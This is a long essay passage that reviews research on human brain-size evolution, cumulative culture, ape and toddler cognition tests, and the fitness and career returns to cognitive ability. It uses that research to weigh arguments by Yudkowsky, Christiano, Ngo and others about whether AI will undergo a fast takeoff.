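Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, reanalysed the data and concluded that brain size had been stable for 300,000 years. More than half of the 987 specimens came from the last 100 years, while only 23 came from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When they averaged the measurements within each 100-year interval, the decline disappeared.

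*Human brains have shrunk*, the original team's reply, argues that this averaging can give one skull from a poorly sampled century the same weight as hundreds from another. The team added new skulls and compared the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, with the period since. Average volume was 100 to 150 cm³ lower afterward, a difference of roughly one standard deviation. An earlier study of 14,000 skulls found a drop of the same size.

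A decline in human brain size since the Pleistocene is likely, because many studies with different samples and methods have found one. The timing is much less certain, because a difference between two long periods doesn't show when the change happened, and data from around 3,000 years ago are still sparse. Human bodies also became smaller over the same period, which may account for part of the decline.

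The decline, if real, has several possible explanations. *k* may have fallen because people could rely on others' knowledge, or *c* may have risen because food became scarcer or poorer. Yudkowsky raises a third possibility, that fitness returns have flattened enough for improvements in brain design to make brains smaller. He points out that people would not have become less intelligent in that case, because a more efficient brain can do the same work with less tissue.

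### Models of what drove the growth

Ben-Dor and Barkai classify about two dozen explanations of human evolution, including climate, cooking, hunting and social competition. They argue that a problem of fixed size can't explain two million years of continued change, because the selection pressure stops once a species has solved it. The problem has to keep growing, preferably because each solution creates a harder version of it. They propose a decline in the size of the animals available to hunt. In the small model, this would be a steady rise in *k*, which enlarges the brain under any form of diminishing returns.

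In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner compared some of these causes in a mathematical model that predicts brain size in kilograms. In the model, each female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. She uses her brain to learn skills that help her obtain more energy. She may face nature alone or with a partner, compete with another individual, or join a partner to compete with another pair.

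In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) best reproduced human brain and body size with a mix of 60% solitary challenges from nature, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups. Facing nature alone favoured larger brains, while cooperation favoured smaller ones because individuals could rely on a partner's skills. Competition between individuals started arms races, but the resulting brains used too much energy to last. A mix of 80% solitary and 20% cooperative challenges produced Neanderthal brain and body sizes.

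In the model, brains also reached human size only when the benefits of learning diminished slowly as individuals became more skilled. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles suggest that accumulated culture could have kept learning worthwhile by giving skilled people more to learn, though the model doesn't represent culture directly. If they are right, the benefit curve itself changed during human evolution, so we can't simply extend a fixed curve to larger brains.

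The model can't measure how ability rises with brain size, because its assumptions about energy use already make adult skill proportional to adult brain mass. Its match to hominin brain sizes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the mix of challenges for each species to fit that species' brain and body size.

How the modeled brains grow to those sizes is a better test, and the results are mixed. The model gets much of the timing of human childhood and adolescence right, although the researchers also adjusted some settings to fit human growth. But in the model, Neanderthal brains reach their final size too early, and *Homo habilis* brains swing between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before settling.

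### Is the large brain a by-product?

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) uses a later version of the model that follows evolution step by step and separates what selection favours directly from what changes along with it. In the model, selection directly favours only the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility. Brains get larger because genetic changes that increase follicle numbers also tend to enlarge the brain, which would make the human brain's large size a by-product of selection for fertility.

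Much of this result follows from how the model defines fitness, so it is less damaging to Yudkowsky's argument than it sounds. The model holds survival constant and makes fertility depend only on follicles, so no other organ could be under direct selection. A larger brain can still help a female obtain energy, which helps her produce follicles. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that a larger brain increase reproduction by some route, which it usually does early in the simulated growth.

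The later stages of the model are a more serious problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because its first step assumes that evolution can adjust brain size separately from everything else. In the model, by the time brains reach human size, slightly smaller ones would typically increase fitness. They don't evolve because genes control how the growing body divides energy between tissues, so changing brain size also changes other traits. Some genetic evidence fits a link between the brain and reproduction. For example, many of the genes active in the brain are also active in the testes, but this doesn't show that the link was strong enough to enlarge the brain.

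## Why humans outperform chimpanzees: individual brains or accumulated culture

Hominin brains grew quickly on the scale of animal history, whatever the cause. The human and chimpanzee lines split six or seven million years ago, more than 500 million years after the first animals with brains appeared. Today there are over 8 billion humans and at most about 300,000 chimpanzees, whose survival depends on what humans do. Some AI forecasters infer that a small improvement to an AI could produce a similarly large gain in power, and therefore a fast takeoff.

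The inference relies on four premises:

1. Humans are far more powerful than chimpanzees.
2. The biological difference between the two species is small.
3. Humans are so powerful because that difference made individual brains much more capable.
4. AI will improve in the way that human ancestors did.

Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, and most people in the debate accept the second. They disagree about whether the extra power lies in individual brains or in culture, and about whether evolution is a good guide to AI development.

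### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Comparing adult humans with adult chimpanzees can't separate the effects of brains from those of culture, because adult humans have spent decades learning what other people discovered. Young children have had much less time to learn. In *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared apes with children aged two and a half, who had not learned to read or gone to school. They tested 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007).

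The children and apes all took the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks. The physical tasks tested their grasp of space, quantities and causes. The social tasks tested communication, learning from others and theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or wants. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to get a prize out of a tube. The children copied the method, while the apes bit the tube or tried to break it.

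Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans 59%. In the social trials, children scored 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans do not simply have more general intelligence than apes. Under their cultural intelligence hypothesis, children have special skills for learning from other people, and these skills give them access to what their group knows.

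The tie on physical tasks is surprising if brain size is what matters, because a child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's. But the child's brain is immature, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children matched them with a quarter of the experience.

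Wobber et al. (2014) studied how these abilities develop, partly by following 44 young apes for three years. At age two, children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks. By age four, the children were ahead and the apes had not improved. On social tasks, the children already led at two, and their lead had grown by four. The tie in 2007 may therefore depend on the age at which Herrmann's team tested the children. The children may have pulled ahead on physical tasks because human brains keep developing for longer, or because two years of talking with adults taught them a lot about physical objects.

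The battery also separates species poorly. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and found that they did about as well as apes, although a macaque's brain is less than a quarter as heavy as a chimpanzee's. Ravens, whose brains are far smaller still, also matched the apes. If macaques and chimpanzees score about the same on the battery, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two reason equally well. The social results have a different problem, which is that the experimenters were human, so only the children were learning from their own species.

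Learning from others and solving problems alone may not be separate abilities. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Both groups lived in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems and restraining impulses, and they explored more cautiously. Forss and colleagues suggest that a species with more chances to learn from others also evolves better learning in general. But wild Bornean orangutans have smaller skulls, so brain size could also explain the result.

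### Knowledge that builds up

Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how culture evolves, argue that humans owe their success mainly to cumulative culture, the knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to. Cumulative culture can produce tools such as the kayak, which nobody could invent from scratch in one lifetime.

One example is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that local people ate safely because they knew how to prepare it. Burke and Wills didn't use the full method, grew weaker on this diet, and died. Their intelligence could not replace the knowledge that local people had built up over generations.

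A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why a small improvement in learning from others could have such large effects. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of new knowledge and passes on a share *p* of everything it knows. The total grows until each generation loses as much as it adds, which happens at

knowledge = 1 ÷ (1 − p).

| Share passed on | Knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|
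| 50% | 2 units |
| 90% | 10 units |
| 95% | 20 units |
| 99% | 100 units |
| 100% | grows without limit |

Individuals in the model are equally inventive in every row of the table. The AI researcher Richard Ngo cites similar results in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, where raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles how long the skill is likely to survive. One reply is that some skills are harder to teach than others, as building a house is harder to teach than catching a fish. Skills would then become teachable at different times, and the overall gain would be more gradual than in the table.

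Boyd and Richerson also explain why so few species developed cumulative culture. The first animal born with a talent for copying complicated skills can't use it, because no animal around it has such skills. The extra brain tissue burdens it without any benefit. A species may therefore need to become good at learning from others for some other reason before cumulative culture can begin.

The human record shows that a large brain isn't enough by itself. People had brains of modern size 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so our species lived entirely by hunting and gathering for 96% of its history. Early human brains may not have been fully modern, since the skull reached its present rounded shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Even so, the first farms appeared more than 20,000 years after the end of that period.

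Climate, as well as slow accumulation, may help explain that delay. Richerson, Boyd and the anthropologist Robert Bettinger have argued that the climate of the last ice age was too dry and changeable for farming. Once it became steadier, people in several parts of the world took up farming independently. This suggests that the necessary abilities had existed for a long time, and it is hard to explain by a lucky mutation in one place.

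### Could a chimpanzee learn algebra?

The obvious reply is that chimpanzees couldn't use human culture even if they had it. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees that can transfer skills directly between brains, and a critic who objects that they probably wouldn't understand linear algebra even in a million years.

Attempts to raise chimpanzees among people support the critic. In the 1960s, two American psychologists raised a chimpanzee named Washoe almost like a child, and she learned more than a hundred signs of American Sign Language. But no chimpanzee has learned to read a book or do algebra. The table compares the two ingredients.

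| | Little accumulated culture | Modern human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee brain | Simple tools in the wild | A hundred or so signs |
| Human brain | Stone tools, hunting and gathering | Algebra and spacecraft |

Individual brainpower or accumulated culture alone brings a modest gain, and the two together bring a huge one. Yudkowsky compares dividing the credit between them to dividing a portfolio's known total return between shares and bonds, where crediting more to one means crediting less to the other. That works when the contributions are added together. If brains and culture multiply each other's effects, there is no correct way to divide the credit, just as we can't say how much of a field's area comes from its length.

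Citing the Moon landing therefore overstates the returns to individual brains. But crediting culture doesn't refute the fast-takeoff argument, because a small biological change still led to an enormous gain in power, even if most of that gain came through what people could then learn from each other.

### Culture in other animals

Biologists used to regard cumulative culture as uniquely human, but recent studies have made that view harder to defend. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a puzzle box that none of them solved in three months. They then trained one chimpanzee in each group to open it, and 14 others learned how. The same year, Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn a two-step way of opening a box from trained bees, but never worked it out without a trained companion.

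In these experiments, animals learned things from others that they don't discover alone. But humans supplied the solution each time, so the experiments don't show that wild animals keep building on such discoveries. A 2025 study by Elliot Howard-Spink and colleagues came closer to natural conditions by simulating wild orangutans. In the simulations, young orangutans needed the company of others to learn the full adult diet of roughly 250 foods. This suggests that adults know more about food than one orangutan could learn alone in a lifetime.

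Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman have proposed that human culture stands out because it is open-ended and keeps producing new possibilities, while the cultures of other animals accumulate a little and then stop. That fits the model above, in which every species that passes anything on accumulates something, but only near-perfect transmission lets a species accumulate a great deal. If so, our ancestors improved an ability that other apes already had, and they could have done so gradually even though the eventual effects were abrupt.

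### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that humans became powerful very quickly, but denies that AI will do the same. He argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, not for technology, science or passing on culture. The skills overlap a little, which is why evolution eventually produced humans, but simple changes that would make a chimpanzee much better at technology could easily have gone unused.

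Evolution also can't favour a skill now because it will help distant descendants. It acts mainly on individuals, who may gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. A trait that has not been selected for can change abruptly once selection begins to favour it.

AI developers, in contrast, select for usefulness all the time. If a simple change would make an AI much more useful, someone will probably make it while the AI is still weak. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly steadily.

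He also argues that one example is limited evidence. Suppose that, before looking at human evolution, we gave his explanation a one-in-three chance of being true if intelligence improves like other technologies. The leap from apes to humans would then have had at least a one-in-three chance of happening under that assumption. Even if the rival view made the leap certain, seeing it should at most triple the odds in the rival's favour.

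Ngo breaks Christiano's argument into two questions. The first is whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He estimates a 50% chance that the answer to the first is yes and a 30% chance for the second. If the answers are independent, the chance that both are yes is 15%.

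Ngo considers why other animals lack advanced cultural skills. He gives a 45% chance that the main reason is Christiano's explanation, that evolution did not directly select for these skills. He gives a 40% chance that it is because the skills are of little use to an animal without nearly human abilities in other areas, and 15% that it is because they are too complex for such an animal to acquire. Either of the last two explanations would strengthen the case for a fast takeoff, because an AI might also gain a great deal once its other skills were good enough.

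Ngo's doubts about the second question are more convincing. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Developers also shape an AI's abilities only indirectly, by choosing a training task that they hope will produce the abilities they want, so training could miss an important skill just as evolution did. And if an overlooked idea works better with more computing power, finding it late could cause a larger jump than finding it early.

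However, Ngo's second question concerns only changes that matter as much as language, so progress could be fairly steady even if developers missed some simple changes that mattered less. Ngo calls Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

In a 2021 reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky points out that selection for making handaxes and outwitting rivals produced minds that could later build nuclear power stations, although no ancestor had needed to. Relatively few genetic changes made many new kinds of task possible at once. That is a fact about how minds can be built, whatever evolution was selecting for, so an AI developer might find something similar.

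He also objects that Christiano treats steady progress as the default and then looks for reasons to set aside the exceptions. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, so having nearly all of a technology's ideas doesn't always produce nearly all of its results. Christiano replies that large jumps mostly happen where few people are working and become rarer as a field attracts money and attention.

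Yudkowsky is right that human abilities extend far beyond the tasks that shaped them. But humans could think this broadly long before they developed nuclear power, which also required thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. His nuclear power example is better evidence for a sudden widening of what a mind can learn than for a sudden jump in what it can do.

### A bottleneck peculiar to evolution

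AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that humans leapt ahead because culture began to preserve learning that was otherwise lost at death, a waste that AI development doesn't share. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one adjustment to the genes. Nearly all of that learning disappears with the animal, but if culture saves even one part in 10,000, knowledge advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

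The figure is very rough, because it assumes that one adjustment to a brain is worth as much as a generation of natural selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more. His argument requires only that the ratio be very large, and human technology has certainly changed much faster than human genes.

AI developers put most of their computing power into training a few large models. None would train millions of short-lived models, discard what each had learned and keep only small changes to the starting design. Pope concludes that AI development wastes no comparable amount of learning that a small change could recover, so the human leap is not evidence that AI will make one. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible for other reasons, such as AIs doing AI research or gathering their own training data.

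Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, doubts that so much learning was ever wasted. Animals pass on what they know in many ways, including teaching and imitation. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing, so they seem suited to learning by watching. If preserving knowledge was so valuable and animals already had the means to do it, it is odd that they didn't evolve to take advantage of it.

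Kulveit suggests that culture may have started a second kind of evolution, in which ideas compete and spread between brains. This process led to fire, language and trade, each of which made further gains possible. On this account, the lack of a starting point was a bigger obstacle than the limit on how much information parents could pass on. An AI could also lack a starting point, and Kulveit's main objection is that we can't rule this out because we don't know which account is right.

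Boyd and Richerson's explanation partly accounts for why the opportunity went unused. A talent for complex imitation brings little benefit until there is something complex to imitate, so the ability to do simple copying could exist for millions of years without leading to anything more complex. A commenter who disagreed with Kulveit adds that, without language, teaching and imitation can pass on very little general knowledge about the world.

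Early hominins had neither a large body of knowledge nor the skills to absorb one, and each was of little use without the other. AI language models, by contrast, train on an enormous amount of human writing from the beginning. They may still get suddenly better at using that knowledge, but it doesn't have to build up first.

### Gains that can happen only once

If language explains most of the human advantage, that is another objection to fast takeoff. A species can acquire language only once, so we can't expect the same gain again from an AI that already has it, however large it grows.

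In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed this threshold, perhaps going only 1% of the way past it. He argues that people pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it, while AIs could copy complete skills from one to another.

He then gives the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little could matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing. Suppose a civilisation's output is its population times the share of knowledge that people pass on. A hundred million people who share nothing then produce nothing, while a thousand people who share 1% produce 10 units. Raising the share from 1% to 100% multiplies output by only 100, so a thousand people who share everything produce 1,000 units, far fewer than the million produced by a hundred million people who share 1%.

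Yudkowsky answers with the example of the printing press, which helped people who could already talk and write to share knowledge, yet which he thinks brought larger gains than speech or writing had. The example is suggestive, but the Industrial Revolution came about three centuries after Gutenberg's press, and much else changed in that time.

Generality might be another one-time gain. Humans can grasp ideas that chimpanzees apparently can't represent at all, such as the number 37. Perhaps a mind that reaches the human level can think about anything, which would leave no further generality to gain. A similar result in computer science is that a very simple computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.

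Yudkowsky thinks this version is much weaker. Someone who can't understand linear algebra could, with endless time and paper, simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand. The simulated von Neumann would understand the algebra, but the person doing the calculations still wouldn't. Being able to carry out any calculation is therefore different from having a mind suited to every subject.

He accepts that hominins crossed real thresholds and that growth records can hardly test whether any more remain. But he thinks it very unlikely that such a young species has already crossed all the important ones. Humans can't add hardware to their brains or rewrite how they think, and an AI might do both. These are good reasons to expect further gains, but not much help in estimating their size. The objection that language was a one-time gain still limits what the comparison with chimpanzees can prove, because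 we can't use that gain to predict what the next doubling of brain size would bring.

### Placing the innovation earlier

Yudkowsky's account of the gap changed. In 2013 he wrote that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees were "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that they lay more in how the brain works than in its size. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who was then at Open Philanthropy, he relied more on a comparison with dinosaurs and elephants.

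Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence came simply from adding neurons, large dinosaurs should have developed it first, because a very large animal could run a human-sized brain on a much smaller share of its energy. He concluded that hominins must have had better algorithms. But because natural selection works gradually, he expected 95% of the improvements to have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. When Cotra asked about a major innovation after that split, he said his model did not require one in the same way, though he still expected many changes to brain circuitry as hominin brains grew.

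In Cotra's later summary, Yudkowsky thought an innovation occurred somewhere between dinosaurs and an early primate or bird, after which those lineages gained more from larger brains. But a commenter on Shulman and Yudkowsky understood him to expect further innovations within the human lineage, including one that gave human thought its generality.

Shulman proposed that large animals benefit less from intelligence, perhaps 4 to 10 times less than humans do. By his own figures, this isn't enough of an explanation. He puts an elephant at 40 times a human's weight, and energy use rises roughly as body mass to the power 0.75, so the elephant has about 16 times the energy budget (40^0.75). A human brain would use a sixteenth of the share of an elephant's energy that it uses of a person's. Even with a tenth of the benefit, the elephant would get a better return on that brain than a human does.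 Shulman says his explanations are not fully satisfying, although denser neuron packing in primates and birds may account for part of the difference.

Christiano thinks the difference between humans and chimpanzees is mostly due to brain size. He extrapolated from the link between brain size and test scores among people to estimate that chimpanzees would fall about 4 standard deviations below the human average, which he considered enough to explain much of the gap. Yudkowsky objected that people who score that low often have damaged brains, so their scores may be a poor guide to how a smaller, healthy brain would perform.

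As for elephants, Christiano replies that evolution often fails to produce things that would work. Birds show that a small, efficient brain can be clever, yet mammals never evolved one like it. He thinks primates merely reached human-level intelligence first, and that elephants might have reached it within tens of millions of years.

If the decisive innovation is as old as Cotra's summary implies, the human lineage spent its last few million years enlarging and adjusting a design that already worked. Cotra asked why the equivalent innovation in AI should then still be to come. It might have been the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the standard method for training them. In that case, the comparison with human evolution would no longer be a reason to expect another decisive breakthrough.

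## Does greater cognitive ability bring better outcomes?

Shulman's explanation for why elephants never evolved human-level minds assumes that a cleverer elephant would gain little from its cleverness. That could be true however much ability a larger brain adds. *Returns to intelligence*, a forum post, shows how easily greater ability can be confused with better outcomes. It describes a man who heard about a wooden puzzle, a cube made from 14 awkward pieces, and solved it in his head in about three hours. A reader replied that the story is good evidence that people's abilities vary widely, but no evidence that such ability achieves anything important. The post's author agreed.

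### Memory and lifespan in chickadees

The clearest evidence from the wild comes from mountain chickadees, small songbirds that hide tens of thousands of food items each autumn and depend on them in winter. Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, tested the memory of 227 wild birds fitted with electronic leg tags. They hung feeders in groups of eight, only one of which would open for each bird, and counted how many wrong feeders the bird tried first. A bird choosing at random would make about 3.5 errors per visit.

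Chickadees that made fewer spatial memory errors lived longer. The researchers' model predicts a lifespan of 3.1 years for the birds with the best spatial memory and 1.2 years for those with the worst. Each extra error per visit was associated with a lifespan about a third shorter. Chickadees lay about seven eggs once a year, so two more years could bring 14 more offspring. Extra food from the experiment doesn't explain the result, because every bird eventually got a seed on each visit and good learners made no more visits than poor ones.

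After four days, the researchers changed which feeder opened for each bird. How quickly a bird learned the new location had no clear link with its lifespan. Performance on the first task also didn't predict performance on the second. So in the same birds, one mental ability went with a much longer life and another did not. That makes sense for an animal that lives on hidden food, but it means we can't derive a single rate of return on ability from the chickadees.

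The study doesn't prove that memory lengthened the birds' lives, because a chick that ate well might grow up with both a better memory and a stronger body.

### Mixed results in other animals

Quick learning can even be associated with earlier death. For *The quick are the dead* (2018), Madden, Langley and colleagues raised pheasant chicks, taught them which locations or colours marked a hidden mealworm, and then reversed the rule. They released the birds into the wild and had usable results for 154. Birds that adjusted slowly to the reversal were more likely to survive to four months of age. These birds had also explored less as chicks, so they may have stayed closer to the release pen, where food was plentiful and foxes couldn't enter. Learning the original rule quickly was associated with better survival in heavy birds but worse survival in light ones.

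Rochais, Schradin and Pillay tested 143 wild striped mice for *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023). They found that those better at solving problems and restraining impulses survived longer, but a combined score for general intelligence did not predict survival.

Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, reviewed 45 studies covering 26 species and 211 tested relationships between cognitive ability and fitness. Of these relationships, 149 were not statistically significant, 48 favoured the abler animals and 14 favoured the less able ones.

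A count like this can hide a real effect. If the true correlation were always 0.2 and every study had 50 animals, only about 28% of tests would reach significance. And if ability never mattered, chance should produce about five significant results in each direction, far fewer than 48. But larger studies in the review were less likely to report a significant link, the opposite of what we'd expect if most of the links were real but hard to detect. Selective publication could produce that pattern. About 70% of the significant results were also restricted in some way, such as to one sex, and none of the studies was preregistered.

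The studies may also be too short to measure fitness well. According to Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025), in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, most studies last two or three years, whereas fitness depends on offspring over a lifetime. In social species, a few skilled animals can make decisions that benefit the rest of the group, which narrows the difference in success between more and less able individuals.

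### Survival in large-brained species

Comparisons between species look more favourable. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (2007) found lower adult mortality in bird species with larger brains for their body size. Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, compared 384 species and found that those with relatively larger brains also have longer maximum lifespans. Both studies measured brain size rather than cognitive ability, so they test together whether larger brains bring greater ability and whether greater ability improves survival.

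Fitness depends on reproduction as well as lifespan. Primate species whose brains are one SD larger for their body size start breeding 0.6 SD later and have a birth rate 0.5 SD lower, while their maximum lifespan is only 0.2 SD longer. That gain in lifespan looks too small to make up for the slower reproduction. Song and van Schaik (2025) argue in *Slowly but Surely* that better survival of the young makes up the difference. In 18 wild primate species, a one SD increase in relative brain size was associated with 0.77 SD better survival to breeding age.

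Much of that advantage appears in the first year of life, when an infant can do little for itself, so Song and van Schaik attribute it to parents protecting and feeding their young more effectively. They acknowledge that selection in slow-living species may instead favour mothers that stay alive to raise each infant, whatever their brain size. The link between larger brains and longer adult lives also has exceptions. It is absent in whales and dolphins, and reversed in carnivores whose young have many helpers.

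Circumstances matter within a species too. *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* compared small birds that owls had caught with those that had escaped, in a sample of 486 from two Finnish winters. Birds with larger heads escaped more often, but only when the risk from owls was high.

This fits Shulman's point that the benefit of intelligence depends on hands, diet and way of life. Shulman adds that selection removes harmful mutations more slowly where thinking matters less. A grazing animal's brain, for example, would then carry more defects, so the animal could get less ability from its brain as well as less benefit from that ability.

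Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that the survival value of general intelligence is unproven. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and mass extinctions have not favoured clever species. But Klotz is comparing a whole group of related species with a single one, and chose the group because it survived, while many other simple animals died out. Sol and colleagues cite evidence that bird species that often invent new ways of feeding cope better with new environments and are less likely to go extinct when their habitat changes. Klotz's stronger point is that humans have created threats to their own survival, which counting offspring would not reveal in advance.

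### Test scores and job performance

For people, the most studied outcome is job performance. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated its correlation with general cognitive ability at 0.51. Paul Sackett and his colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in 2022. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explain why in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

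The dispute is about range restriction. If a company hires only applicants with high scores, its employees differ less in ability than its applicants did. Ability then seems to matter less among the employees, so researchers adjust its correlation with job performance upwards. They usually know how much the range has narrowed only in studies that tested applicants and followed those hired. Earlier researchers applied the same adjustment to every study, but about 80% of studies tested people who already had the job. Most of them had not been hired using the test being studied, so Sackett and colleagues think their range had narrowed very little.

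Newer data give lower figures still. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before adjustment and 0.22 after it.

Critics have defended the larger adjustments. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* reports that scores on ability tests typically vary only about 70% as much among workers as in the wider group. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* argues that many employers do select for ability, and that the revised estimate ignores how complex each job is. Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that it supports adjusting when the necessary information exists. The dispute continued in September 2025, when *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues,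 again argued for using the tests.

If the 70% figure applied to every study, the standard formula for direct selection would raise a correlation from 0.31 to 0.42, or from 0.22 to 0.31. So even if the critics are right about the adjustment, the recent studies would still fall well short of 0.51.

The measure of performance matters at least as much. Most studies use supervisors' ratings, which also reflect likeability and effort. In US Army data described in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, ability correlated at only 0.15 with a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers, but at 0.65 with general proficiency at soldiering. The second figure may overstate the role of ability, because it draws on tests of job knowledge, which partly measure how well someone learns.

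The benefit also varies between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues' figures imply that the correlation lies between about 0.13 and 0.49 in the middle 80% of settings. If the revision is right, Shulman's figures for people, which rise to 0.6 for scientists and doctors, look too high. This does not affect his argument about animals, which depends on how the benefit differs between ways of life rather than on its absolute size.

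### Small correlations and large differences

Selecting people for ability can make ability look unimportant among those selected. Suppose ability correlates at 0.5 with research performance in the whole population, and a university admits only people with IQs above 130. Their scores vary about a third as much as everyone's, so the correlation among them is only 0.19, although each IQ point still adds as much to performance as before. Selecting people by degree, or by anything else related to ability, has a similar effect. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the students who were admitted.

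A correlation that looks weak can also produce large differences among the highest achievers. The table shows how many people out of 10,000 at each level of ability would reach the top 1 in 1,000 for achievement, assuming ability and achievement both follow bell curves.

| Ability | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 SD above | 16 | 17 | 14 |
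| 2 SD above | 30 | 45 | 79 |
| 3 SD above | 55 | 108 | 332 |

When ability and achievement correlate at 0.3, ability accounts for only 9% of the variation in achievement. Someone 3 SD above average in ability is still 18 times as likely as an average person to reach the top group of achievers, though 99% of people with that much ability don't reach it. The top group's average ability is only about 1 SD above the mean, because there are so many more people of ordinary ability.

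### The plateau among top earners

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Average ability also levelled off in the most prestigious occupations, but less clearly.

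The Swedish study shows how able the highest earners are, not how much the most able people earn, so its plateau doesn't show that ability stops raising pay above a certain level. Suppose that pay rises steadily with ability, and that one person in 200, regardless of ability, also gets a lucky break that puts them above everyone else. The top 0.5% of earners would then have only average ability, although an extra point of ability would still raise pay as much as ever. Such a plateau is still good evidence that something other than ability decides who reaches the very top.

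The test is also too coarse to distinguish exceptional men from able ones, because it uses a nine-point scale and about one man in 25 gets the top grade. The result may not hold elsewhere. In *Steeper at the top* (2024), Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found that the relationship between ability and earnings in Finland and Norway became steeper among high earners.

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris tested whether the benefits of cognitive ability fade or reverse at high scores. They used four long-running studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. People with higher ability in youth tended to have better results in most areas of education, work, health and social life. A curved relationship explained only about 0.1% more of the variation in results than a straight line, and the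 researchers found no point at which higher scores stopped being useful.

This is strong evidence against the popular idea of a threshold at an IQ of 120, but much weaker evidence about the extremes. In a sample of that size, only about 65 people should score above 145, so even a sharp change at that level would barely affect the fitted curve.

### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, has far more people at the extremes. It gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for students about four years older. Many bright children get nearly full marks on tests for their own age, but their SAT scores are more spread out.

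About 40 years later, researchers looked at the careers of 1,650 participants who had scored in the top 1%. About 4% had tenure at a major research university, and the group had produced 7,572 refereed articles and 681 patents. Within the top 1%, children with the highest scores later earned more doctorates and patents than those with the lowest. That difference remained among people with similar degrees, so better qualifications don't fully explain it.

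Of 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000, 44% earned doctorates, compared with about 2% of Americans in general. Of 259 equally high scorers in a similar programme at Duke University, 37% earned doctorates and 9% held patents. These results are strong evidence that extra ability is still useful above the threshold for the top 1%. But they don't isolate its effect, because the children's families had chosen to enter them in a talent search, and an exceptional score could itself bring encouragement and special courses.

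### Who becomes an inventor

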